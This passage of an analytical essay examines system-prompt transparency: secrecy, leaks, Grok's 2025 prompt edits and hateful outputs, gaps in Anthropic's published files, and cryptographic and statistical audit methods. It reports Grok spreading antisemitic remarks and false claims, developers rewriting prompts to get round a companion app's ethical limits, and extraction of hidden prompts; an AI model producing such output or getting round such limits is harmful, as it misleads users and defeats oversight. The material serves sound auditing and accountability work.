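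We shouldn't read too much into the 89 per cent. The participants were not typical members of the public, since 44 per cent used AI every day and only about 12 per cent hadn't known or suspected that system prompts existed. They also didn't have to give anything up when they said yes to transparency. We would learn more about how much they value it from a survey that offered a choice between a published prompt and, say, a product that was harder to misuse.

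### Publication, secrecy or confidential review

System prompts deserve particular attention because, as Neumann and colleagues point out, people without technical training can read and criticise them, which they can't do with a model's weights. When the prompt is hidden, users may mistake an instruction for a trait of the model. A user who gets a curt answer from Millbrook Library's chatbot might decide that AI is bad at explaining things, when the library had set a limit of two sentences. Developers have a similar interest in seeing prompts. After finding signs that OpenAI's API adds a hidden prompt for GPT-5, Willison wrote that he would be much more comfortable if he knew exactly what was in it.

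Companies also have fair reasons to keep their prompts private. Someone who knows the exact wording of a safety rule can look for a request it doesn't cover, and a competitor can copy a prompt that took months to get right. Lin and colleagues want more oversight, but they accept that these reasons partly justify the secrecy.

The security argument is weaker if secret prompts leak anyway, and the collections on GitHub suggest that they often do. Patsakis and colleagues warn against treating an order not to reveal the prompt as effective protection. In a sample covering all 62 companies, 35 had some defence against manipulation in their prompts, and most of these relied on such an order alone. A collection of leaked prompts can't show how often secrecy fails, because it leaves out the prompts that nobody managed to extract. It does show that secrecy can hide a prompt from ordinary users but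 not from attackers, who will find the leaked copy on GitHub. A user who wonders why the chatbot refused a request probably won't look there.

As a compromise between publishing prompts and keeping them secret, Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their prompts to independent auditors before releasing a product. The auditors would check them in confidence against standard criteria. A prompt that passed could receive a certificate that anyone can look up, and a developer whose prompt failed would get a report on what to fix. This would protect trade secrets and could cover text that even Anthropic doesn't publish.

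Auditing prompts is difficult because a company can change one in minutes. The published Claude Sonnet prompt went through 12 versions in less than two years, and a certificate for the first would have been little evidence about the last. Auditors would need to see every revision and be able to confirm that the product uses the text they approved. The public would also have to trust the auditors, whereas anyone can read a published prompt and complain about it.

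Courts may end up policing some system prompts after the fact. Lin and colleagues describe how a Shanghai court sentenced two developers to prison for writing and modifying system prompts to get round the ethical limits of their AI companion app. The threat of prosecution might deter developers from writing the worst prompts, but it depends on someone preserving the old versions, and prosecution comes too late for the people who used the app.

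A company could publish the rules in its system prompt about what its chatbot may say and how it should treat people, and leave the technical instructions to confidential review. The people in the survey would probably accept this. When they chose particular topics to see, they were most interested in safety and the quality of answers. Only 7.6 per cent of their choices were for deployment and operation, which includes instructions for tools.

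## What have dated prompt files shown about changes in behaviour?

A prompt file shows what a company told its chatbot at one point in time. A version history also shows what the company changed and when, so a reader can check whether the chatbot's behaviour changed too. xAI keeps Grok's prompts on GitHub, where each saved change, called a commit, has a date and a diff showing the added and deleted lines.

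A reader can compare two consecutive versions of a prompt line by line, find out when the change took effect, and predict how it should affect the replies. They can then look for that effect by comparing replies from before and after the change. For example, if Millbrook Library deletes its two-sentence limit on 10 March, replies should get longer, but their accuracy about opening hours should stay about the same. It helps to write the prediction down before looking at the replies, because someone who starts from a strange reply can nearly always find a line in a long prompt that seems to explain it.

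Even when the prediction comes true, something else may have changed on the same day. If the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the two dates, the observed change in some measure $g$ of the replies is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = \mathbb{E}[g(y) \mid \theta_1, s_1, r_1] - \mathbb{E}[g(y) \mid \theta_0, s_0, r_0]$$

This equals the effect of the prompt only if the weights $\theta$ and the retrieved text $r$ stayed the same and users asked similar questions on both dates. If the library's supplier had also replaced the model on 10 March, the new model could have caused the longer replies.

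Grok is the best-documented case, because xAI changed its prompts often in 2025 and people watched closely after several of the changes went wrong.

### An instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, users of X found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI had no public repository yet, but it didn't try to hide the prompt. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't asked anyone for approval. Fortune also reports that xAI removed the instruction once people pointed it out, and that Babuschkin told critics "the system is working as it should". Two days before adding the instruction, xAI had patched Grok to stop it saying that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more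 'politically incorrect'*.

This instruction named two people and one accusation, and Grok briefly suppressed answers about exactly those people and that accusation. A new model or a change in the search results would be unlikely to produce such a specific match by chance, so the instruction can be linked to Grok's behaviour without an experiment.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) and an earlier sheet from the institute both wrongly date the incident to February 2024. The earlier sheet links to Fortune's article, which is dated 24 February 2025 and mentions that xAI had released Grok 3 the week before. An auditor who relied on the sheets would search for the instruction a year too early.

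### The edit of 14 May

In May 2025, Grok's bot on X started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. This is the false claim that white people there are being systematically exterminated. The bot told users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but xAI partly confirmed this one. The company announced that someone had bypassed its code review and made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. xAI didn't name the person.

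The company promised stricter reviews and constant monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. Neowin said no frontier AI company had done this before, though Anthropic was already publishing Claude's prompts.

Grok later also expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, saying that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI attributed this reply to the same edit. That explanation is harder to accept, because an instruction about South Africa would not obviously lead to doubts about the Holocaust. The prompts xAI published that month told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", as *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* notes, and this instruction seems at least as good an explanation. Comparing the two would require the exact text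 of the unauthorised edit, but the public history starts after it.

### The changes of July

In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly". Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly, and over the holiday weekend the company changed the published prompt, according to PolitiFact. xAI now told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in the version from two months earlier, xAI had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

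The prompt file's history is good evidence of what xAI wanted from this change, especially alongside Musk's complaints. It doesn't show who ordered the change, and Quiroz-Gutierrez found it unclear whether Musk was behind the changes. On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI took it offline.

People who look at a diff can easily misread it. AI Central's *How Grok was Freed*, a blog post, reproduced one from xAI's repository and concluded that changing a single line had turned Grok into MechaHitler. The diff starts with this header:

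`@@ -4,7 +4,6 @@`

The numbers mean that seven lines of the old file, starting at line 4, became six lines of the new one. The post shows seven lines, so xAI had deleted one and added none. A diff normally includes three unchanged lines on each side of a change, so the deleted line must be the fourth, which allowed politically incorrect claims. AI Central had found part of xAI's clean-up and mistaken it for the cause. This deletion did not remove the line about biased media.

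More edits followed within days. Neumann and colleagues use a commit of 12 July to illustrate how fast xAI was rewriting the bot's instructions, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the changes of 11 and 15 July. Together with xAI's own account of the incident, they give this sequence:

| Date in July 2025 | Change to the bot's instructions | In the published history? |
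|---|---|---|
| 6 or 7 | xAI adds the lines on biased media and politically incorrect claims | Yes |
| 7 or 8 | Old instructions return through other code | No, at least for one line that xAI blamed |
| Between 8 and 15 | xAI deletes the line on politically incorrect claims | Yes |
| 11 | xAI tells Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" | Yes |
| 12 | xAI adds further text | Yes |
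| 15 | xAI restores an earlier prompt that allows politically incorrect answers | Yes |

### The line that wasn't there

When xAI published its explanation, it blamed different instructions from the ones Willison had suspected. On 10 July, he had guessed that the two lines from the holiday weekend caused the problem. They were new and sounded relevant, and the trouble had started within about two days.

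According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that an update had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI says it found the harmful ones through ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. It named three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. The first included "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others were instructions to reflect the tone, context and language of the post Grok was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its values and to repeat hate speech already in the thread.

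In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. This finding stands, because the two updates he later added to the post only concern whether a more expensive version of Grok was deliberately hiding its prompt. The apparent hiding may have been a display fault. He also corrected his earlier guess.

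Willison blamed xAI's manual uploads and suggested updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. This would help, but it might not have caught the missing line. xAI traced the fault to code "upstream of the @grok bot", so the old instructions may never have been in the file that an automatic system would copy.

The dates give xAI's account some support. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so if the old instructions were live for 16 hours, they must have returned between the afternoon of 7 July and that morning. A New York Times analysis, summarised by The Decoder, dates the new published lines to 6 July, which would mean they were in use for a while before the old instructions came back. But Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Fortune that xAI changed the prompt on Monday, 7 July. If he is right,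 the two changes may have arrived almost together, and we can learn little from their order.

On 15 July, xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, and the antisemitic replies do not seem to have returned on the same scale. The published line was therefore probably not enough to cause them by itself, though it may have made them worse while the old instructions were active.

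xAI had a reason to prefer its explanation, since old code that returned by accident is less embarrassing than a policy it had just chosen. It also gave no figures for its ablations. Still, removing instructions and checking the result is a much better way to find a cause than comparing dates, and xAI could test text that outsiders had never seen.

The programmer Ian Bicking raised a different objection, which Willison added to his post. Bicking thought it credulous to blame a prompt, because a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism. xAI had described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Both can be right, because even if the model didn't change that week, its training may have left it unusually easy to steer in this direction. The worst replies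 may have required the combination of an instruction to match a thread's tone, a hateful thread and a model prone to following that instruction even there. Giving the three lines and the same threads to several companies' models would test Bicking's point.

### Replaying old prompts

With a published history of prompts, an experimenter can also give one model each old prompt and ask it the same questions. This is a better test than comparing replies from different dates.

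The New York Times tested Grok with system prompts from different dates. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through xAI's API. They asked, for example, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok said it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

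The replay avoids a serious confound: xAI launched Grok 4 on the night of 9 July, so anyone comparing the bot's public posts from 6 and 11 July might have been comparing two models. The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these instructions, and that version gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the prompts were influencing the answers.

By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The direction of the push is therefore less clear than the headlines suggest. The Decoder's summary obscures the leftward shift by reporting that answers on social issues "still leaned left", which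 could mean that they hadn't moved.

Suppose 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, the smallest majority that fits this description. If each of the 35 were equally likely to move either way, the chance of at least 21 moving right would be

$$\sum_{k=21}^{35} \binom{35}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{35} \approx 0.16$$

The count alone is therefore fairly weak evidence of a general shift to the right. The split between economic and social questions makes it less likely that the changes were pure chance, and some individual answers changed a lot. But the result fits better with a prompt that moved Grok in different directions on different subjects than with one that simply made it conservative.

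A replay also can't fully recreate the bot that people used. The reporters asked their survey questions without a thread from X, and the Future of Life Institute notes that xAI adds its own prefix to API requests. The replay with the May prompt didn't reproduce the answer that had annoyed Musk in June, when the bot readily told a user which side's violence was deadlier. The user's wording, the thread or ordinary randomness could explain the difference.

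### Is the repository still current?

xAI promised in 2025 to keep the repository up to date, and that November the Future of Life Institute credited it with releasing Grok's full prompts regularly. The record was already less complete than this suggests. xAI's own GitHub page still gave 2 September as the date of the last update in late October.

Grok's behaviour changed that autumn without any documented change of version. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how readily Grok 4 validated ethnonationalist pseudo-science.

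On the web, Grok's scores in October 2025 averaged 33.2 and ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they averaged 71.0 and ranged from 70 to 75. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times, so a change to the weights behind both services is unlikely to explain the difference. On 7 November, Musk reposted a claim that xAI had updated Grok's system prompts, but xAI published no documentation of an update. Either a new prompt or a change to the web version's search tool would explain the scores.

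xAI did update the repository at least once more. In January 2026, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* put the last change to Grok's published safety rules two months earlier. At the end of May, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, listed the last commit as six months old and rated the project's responsiveness as "Inactive". (The same page still described the repository as actively updated.) Both dates point to November 2025. Whether xAI resumed its updates later in 2026 is unclear, so an auditor should treat the repository as an archive of Grok's 2025 prompts unless it shows newer commits.

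Other sources only partly fill the gap. In July 2026 xAI released the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, including the main system prompt. As Willison noted, xAI published the code in a single commit, so readers can't see how the prompt developed. Outsiders have also posted what they claim is the prompt for Grok 4.2, in which Grok leads a team of agents called Harper, Benjamin and Lucas, but xAI hasn't confirmed it.

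### A quieter change to Claude's prompt

Anthropic's dated prompts also record changes unconnected to any scandal. On 19 November 2025, Anthropic added a passage to the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 telling Claude that if someone is needlessly insulting, it "doesn't need to apologize and can insist on kindness and dignity". Five days later, Willison recorded the same passage in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

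The passage went into the prompts of three models, so it looks more like a general policy than a fix for one model's habit. Anthropic also wrote that Claude is "deserving of respectful engagement", which suggests the company was considering how people treat Claude as well as how useful its replies are. The date and wording don't show whether Claude apologised less afterwards.

The passage does make a clear prediction, though. Claude should apologise less to people who insult it, and about as often as before to everyone else. If $a$ is the share of replies that contain an apology, the effect on rude users beyond any general change is

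$$(a_{\text{rude, after}} - a_{\text{rude, before}}) - (a_{\text{polite, after}} - a_{\text{polite, before}})$$

If apologies to rude users fell from 60 to 35 per cent, and those to polite users from 10 to 8 per cent, the difference between the two changes would be −23 percentage points. A new model that apologised less to everyone would lower both rates, so comparing the changes makes the new model's effect less likely to be mistaken for an effect of this passage.

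An auditor could run the test on any of these models that Anthropic still offers through its API, by sending the same messages with and without the passage. Removing only this passage would be better than comparing two complete versions of the prompt, which may differ in other places too. It may also be the only option for Opus 4.5, because the passage was already there when Willison quoted the prompt on 24 November, and there may be no earlier version to compare.

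## What does a published prompt file leave out?

Replaying a published prompt, as the New York Times did with Grok's, reproduces a chatbot's behaviour only if the file contains all the standing instructions the model receives. Even Anthropic's files, the best available for a chatbot, contain only part of what Claude receives.

### One file, several prompts

On the page that introduces its prompts, Anthropic explains that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search on, use unpublished versions. An earlier edition of the page didn't mention this, so readers could easily have assumed that every chat used the published text. Someone auditing how Claude handles the news will usually want search on, and would then be comparing the replies with the wrong prompt.

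The files also cover only some products. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, regrets that Anthropic publishes no prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its agent for office work. A user can also read the file for the wrong model. Anthropic warns Opus 5 in its prompt (*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026) that the user may have selected the stronger Fable model and that a safeguard may have redirected the query. Anthropic puts this at less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. A user in one of those sessions who looks up the Fable prompt is presumably reading instructions that Opus 5 never received.

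xAI uploaded Grok's prompt files by hand, and their published history never included one of the instructions that the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025.

A company may also give different users different prompts to see which works better. This is the hardest gap to document from outside, and Anthropic doesn't explain what else separates its unpublished versions. Suppose Millbrook Library tries a friendlier prompt on 10 per cent of its users. An auditor with one account has a 10 per cent chance of getting it. With 20 accounts, each assigned at random, the chance that at least one gets it is

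$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The auditor would still have to notice that two or so of the 20 accounts behave differently, and replies vary anyway.

### Tools, reminders and blocks

Anthropic's published prompts omit the descriptions of Claude's tools, which helps explain why leaked Claude prompts are more than six times as long. For *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) got the descriptions by asking Claude, which listed 23 tools. Most have ordinary names like "weather_fetch", but two are called "recommend_claude_apps" and "suggest_connectors". An auditor checking whether Claude promotes Anthropic's products would learn more from those two tools' descriptions than from much of the published file.

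Missing text can also make a version history misleading. In the prompt for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told the model that it could end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. The prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer contains that instruction. Willison had one of OpenAI's models summarise the diff, and the summary described the procedure as replaced. But when he asked Fable 5.1 about ending conversations, its answer included detailed rules, such as trying to redirect the user several times first. According to that answer, the rules came from a separate block, one of several that the software adds after the core prompt depending on which features are on. Other blocks covered memory, past chats, web search and file creation.

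A model's description of its own context is weak evidence, but the rules were specific and Anthropic confirms that unpublished versions exist. If the model was right, Anthropic moved and rewrote the instruction, and a reader of the diff would wrongly conclude that it had been dropped. The rules against inviting users to continue the conversation are also missing from the newer version in that diff. Anthropic had included them to discourage dependence on Claude, and they too may have moved to another block.

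Other instructions arrive only during a conversation. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic names six reminders that it may send when a classifier fires or some other condition is met, including an "ethics_reminder", a "cyber_warning" and a "long_conversation_reminder". It doesn't publish their text. The long-conversation reminder is added to the end of the user's message. Anthropic promises that no reminder will loosen Claude's restrictions.

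Developers who use Claude through the API can similarly insert a system message that applies to only one turn. The message stays in the stored history, but the model doesn't receive it after that turn, so someone who later gets the model to repeat its instructions would miss it.

### Blanks, switches and other people's text

Some published prompts are templates. The Fable 5.1 prompt has a placeholder near the end that the software replaces with the current date and time. This is harmless, but other templates include or omit whole passages. *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a Chinese repost of the files that xAI released in May 2025, shows two switches in the prompt for Grok 3. One removes the line about searching the web and X, and the other adds instructions about memory. Two independent switches give four possible prompts, and the file doesn't show which one a given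 user got.

A deployer may not even be able to publish its full prompt. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without giving it any instructions, and it answered correctly. When he added the system prompt "speak french", it gave the date in French, so his prompt hadn't replaced whatever contained the date. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what seems to be the hidden text, which set a default level of detail of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. If Millbrook Library had built its chatbot on GPT-5 and published its entire system prompt, readers still wouldn't have seen this setting, which directly affects the length of the answers.

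### The same file with different weights

A prompt file also contains nothing about the weights. ChatGPT began flattering users in April 2025 with the arrival of a new model, but the prompt line people blamed was apparently much older. Similarly, Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions, although its published prompt didn't mention him. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that a question about the best type of mango didn't trigger such a search.

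Conversely, a company can change the file to keep the behaviour the same. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 said that Donald Trump was president, because the model might otherwise have denied it. As Willison noted, Anthropic removed the sentence from the prompt for Opus 4.7. That model's training data extended to January 2026, so it could name the president from its weights.

Anthropic also removed an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" from the Opus 4.7 prompt. Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. The instruction was back less than five months later in the Fable 5.1 prompt, and it is also in the Opus 5 prompt. Each model may need different corrections, so comparing two models' prompts can't show which model uses "genuinely" more.

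### The audit of X's code

X, Musk's social network, has published much of the code that chooses posts for its users' timelines. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, tried to find out how much an outsider can learn from it. As with a published prompt, the company has released real working text, but outsiders can't see the system that runs it.

The release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full. Bekavac and Mayer first used X's public claims, from its help pages and posts by its staff, only to decide which parts to inspect. They then started from the code that assembles the timeline and worked backwards. For each part, they checked that the current product uses it and traced every signal it relies on to its source. Each signal led either to a source inside the release or to something missing from it, which they call a dead end. They sorted the parts into four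 classes. The last column below extends these classes to chatbot prompts, which the audit didn't do.

| Class | What outsiders can see | Example from X | Similar case in a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its values | The 48-hour age limit for posts | A rule printed in full, such as Claude's limit of one question per reply |
| II | The logic, but not the values in use | The penalty for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow | Grok's memory instructions, which depend on a switch |
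| III | That the system makes a decision, but not how | Grok's labels for posts | Anthropic's six reminders |
| IV | Only a name or a mention | The list of "evergreen" posts | Claude's prompts for chats with web search |

They found 13 dead ends, including the models that rank posts and the values that control them. A ranking model predicts the probability $p_k$ of each kind of engagement, such as a like or a reply, and the code computes

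$$\text{score} = \Bigl(\sum_k w_k\, p_k\Bigr) \times f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots$$

where the weights $w_k$ set how much each kind of engagement counts and the factors $f$ adjust the result. A reply from an account that the viewer doesn't follow gets two factors of 0.75, which cut its score to about 56 per cent. But all 30 weights in the release are set to zero. With those values every post would score zero, so X must set the real ones elsewhere. The release therefore shows which kinds of engagement X can reward but not which ones it does. The code can also vary the weights at random for each user and day, though this feature is off by default.

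Grok made the system harder to inspect. Since the 2025 update, the code can attach 13 annotations from Grok to each post, covering things like spam, violence and "slop". The release includes neither Grok's prompts nor definitions of these labels, and a label's name is weak evidence of its meaning. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Meta's agent Muse, based on files that a third party posted online. Muse is told that certain sites are on a "safety blocklist", which includes the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. The name "ethics_reminder" in Claude's prompt warrants similar caution.

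One of Grok's labels gives a post's political inclination. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for metrics, and it doesn't affect recommendations. The audit found nothing in the release to contradict this. However, the code can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user was served, and outsiders can't tell whether the logging is on or what X does with the counts.

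Bekavac and Mayer argue that releasing Grok's prompts, training objectives and error rates would move the annotations from Class III to Class II, even without the weights. This seems generous, because in Class II an auditor can see the logic, and most of a language model's logic is in its weights. Elsewhere they assume X would release the weights too. Even then, running Grok again on the same post might give a different label, so they also ask for stored outputs.

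X had left code from 2023 in the release, and it referred to 36 settings that no longer exist there. These would have looked like further dead ends without the check on whether the product still uses each part. Code in the 2023 releases also multiplied the scores of paying users' posts by up to four, but the current product no longer runs it. An auditor of prompts can likewise mistake old text for current text, because a repository may keep an old prompt next to the current one. A shocking line in the old file may have had no effect for a year.

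The audit covers only what X released, and it can't show which parts were running. In March 2023, Musk said X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. The repository's only two substantive updates came in July 2023 and September 2025, about 26 months apart. At the pace Musk described, X would have changed the live system roughly 400 to 800 times in that period. X also published a rewritten version in January 2026, which the audit didn't examine.

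### Publishing on deployment

A company could publish each prompt automatically when it goes live, as Willison urged xAI to do. Open-source programming tools come closest to this. Mistral's Vibe and OpenAI's Codex include their prompt files in the program that people install, so the published text is what the program uses. But the program sends this text to a server, where the company can add more, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5's date.

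No major web chatbot seems to have such a system. Willison runs a partial substitute that checks Anthropic's pages daily and turns them into a version history, but it misses any change to the product that Anthropic hasn't published. Even automatic publication would miss text added by other code, as Grok's old instructions were, and readers would have to trust that the company had connected the right file.

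### Proving which prompt was used

Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash, and changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different hash. If the library publishes the hash of its prompt today and the prompt itself next year, anyone can check whether the two match.

For a prompt that stays secret, a commitment is better, because people could test guesses against a plain hash. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes commitments to models, but they work for any data. The company computes

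$$\text{com} = \text{Commit}(m; \rho)$$

where $m$ is the prompt or model and $\rho$ is a random number. The published value reveals nothing about $m$, and the company can't later pass off a different $m$ as the original. This would stop a company from passing an audit with one prompt and then claiming that it had submitted another. The timing matters, though. In the workflow that the paper sets out, the company sees the audit's test data before it commits, so it could choose a model that does well on those tests.

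A commitment also doesn't show that the company used the text for a particular reply. The user needs some kind of receipt for that, and ArkForge, a software vendor, sells one version. According to its *Your Agent's Instructions Changed. Who Approved That?*, the service hashes a deployer's prompt after all insertions, just before it goes to the model's API, and records the time and the model's name. This would cover templates and switches, but not anything the model developer adds afterwards.

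*AEX* (2026) proposes that the API return a signed receipt linking each request to its output. The paper acknowledges that this would not prove that no hidden prompt was used, or that the reply came from particular weights. Tretyakov's *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* proposes that software check a signature on every text before it enters the context. This could show who wrote a reminder or a tool description, but not whether the instructions in it are good.

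Special hardware allows a stronger proof. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, using a key that their owner can't copy. This is called attestation. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the hardware signs

$$\sigma_{\text{inf}} = \text{Sign}\bigl(h(\pi, \sigma_{\text{in}}, \sigma_M, y)\bigr)$$

in which $h$ is a hash function, $\pi$ is the system prompt, $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_M$ are earlier signatures covering the inputs and the model, and $y$ is the output. If the company swaps the prompt, the signature no longer matches the published text. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that applies a related check to the weights. The fingerprints of the correct files are part of the attested software, which refuses to load a model that doesn't match them.

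Together, these methods could show that a published prompt and a known model produced a given reply. The leading chatbots don't appear to offer users anything like this. Users would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and someone would have to check that the attested software doesn't add extra instructions to the inputs. The signature also wouldn't explain the reply, since a model can receive the published prompt and ignore it.

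### Logs and model records

If the company keeps a record of what the model received and computed, an auditor can check some replies afterwards. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes an existing method called TOPLOC, which stores a compact trace of the model's activations. An auditor reruns the model and compares the traces, which would not match if the model or prompt were different. But the auditor needs the weights and a lot of computing power, which rules out most outsiders. The paper itself proposes replacing the full rerun with a few short proofs.

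*IMMACULATE* (2026) keeps costs down by checking only a random sample. The company publishes a commitment to its model and logs the scores behind each choice of token, which takes about one kilobyte per token, or 300 gigabytes for a million replies of 300 tokens. Suppose auditors check one reply in a thousand and can always recognise a substitute. A company that secretly used a cheaper model for 5,000 replies would be caught with a probability of

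$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993$$

It could still make a few substitutions unnoticed, so the method is better at detecting large-scale cheating than a change that affects a handful of politically important answers.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can already request some non-public data from very large platforms such as X. The act doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that excludes code. Companies don't always cooperate. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for three breaches, one of them over researchers' access to data. Logs of chatbot conversations are also more sensitive than most platform data, and a company that keeps its own logs can leave things out.

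Records of model versions are more common. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give dates and exact identifiers, such as "claude-fable-5-2" for the model launched on 9 November. The published Opus 5 prompt has the same date and lists the new model, so a reader can match the two records. But an identifier doesn't show whether the model's weights have changed. Proving that they haven't would take a published commitment or the statistical tests that outsiders run on a model's replies.

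### Why an incomplete file still helps

One could conclude that partial publication does more harm than good, because the public sees a reassuring page about kindness and fairness while the company keeps the rest private. Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning about "audit-washing" and acknowledge that their work was possible only because X chose to release its code.

But even a partial file commits the company to something people can test. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to answer questions about politicians on every side with the same willingness, effort and tone. An auditor can ask Claude matched questions about rival candidates and compare the answers. If the answers differ in tone without a factual reason, Anthropic has failed to meet its own standard, whatever the unpublished blocks contain. Without the file, the company could reply that it had never promised equal treatment.

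Outsiders can sometimes check, without cryptography, that a published prompt is in use. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 has an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the same request and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl and the confetti. Such a close match would be very unlikely unless the example had been in the model's context or its training. The test works because the example is so odd. It can confirm only that one passage, but a company could help outsiders check by including a few such passages in every prompt.

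The published part also affects how Claude behaves. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a prompt. Readers can also use an incomplete record to find what is missing from it. Willison could spot the instruction missing from Grok's history only because there was a history to search. If OpenAI blamed a failure on a line in ChatGPT's prompt, nobody outside the company could check the line against an official record.

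## How can an auditor tell which route produced a behaviour?

Suppose Millbrook Library's chatbot has started to compliment readers on their taste in books before it answers them. The library may have edited the prompt, its supplier may have replaced the model, or the chatbot may have saved notes that certain readers enjoy praise. An auditor can distinguish these explanations by changing one thing at a time and counting the compliments, but can only change the things they have access to.

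| Access | What the auditor can find out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The live product | How common the behaviour is and whether it has changed | Which route caused it |
| The API, with a chosen prompt | Whether the model does it without a prompt, and what a given prompt adds | Hidden text, routing and filters in the product |
| Switches for search and memory | Whether the behaviour depends on retrieved text or saved notes | Whether the prompt changes along with the switch |
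| Earlier model versions | Whether the behaviour arrived with new weights | Which part of the training taught it |
| Training data and weights | Which examples or rewards taught it | Often little, but few outsiders get this far |

### The live product

Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot the same questions many times, in a new conversation each time, and repeat the test a month later. The software draws every reply at random, so the two batches will differ a little even if nothing about the chatbot has changed. The auditor has to work out whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

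Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a test by Levin and colleagues to look for ideological shifts without seeing the prompt. The auditor asks a few open questions on a topic, such as what role government should play in reducing inequality, several times each on two dates. Software turns every reply into a list of numbers, as in document search, and averages the lists for each date. Let $s_{\text{obs}}$ be the similarity of the two averages. The software then shuffles the replies to each question between the dates at random and computes the similarity again, $s^*$. After $N$ shuffles, the p-value is

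$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles with } s^* \le s_{\text{obs}}}{N}$$

If nothing changed between the dates, the real split should look like one of the shuffled ones. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a detected change.

Kröger and Barkett tried out the test by editing system prompts themselves. In one set of trials, they added a religious outlook to a neutral prompt. In another, they made the model sympathise with a conspiracy theory, told it to let this guide its answers without mentioning it, and then asked only general political questions. Across GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the test caught 222 of 231 religious edits and 185 of 186 conspiracy edits. It raised five false alarms in 183 trials where the prompt stayed the same. It made no mistakes in 50 trials with Grok 4's published prompt, but all 37 edited trials used the same conservative Christian rewrite, so this result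 covers only one edit.

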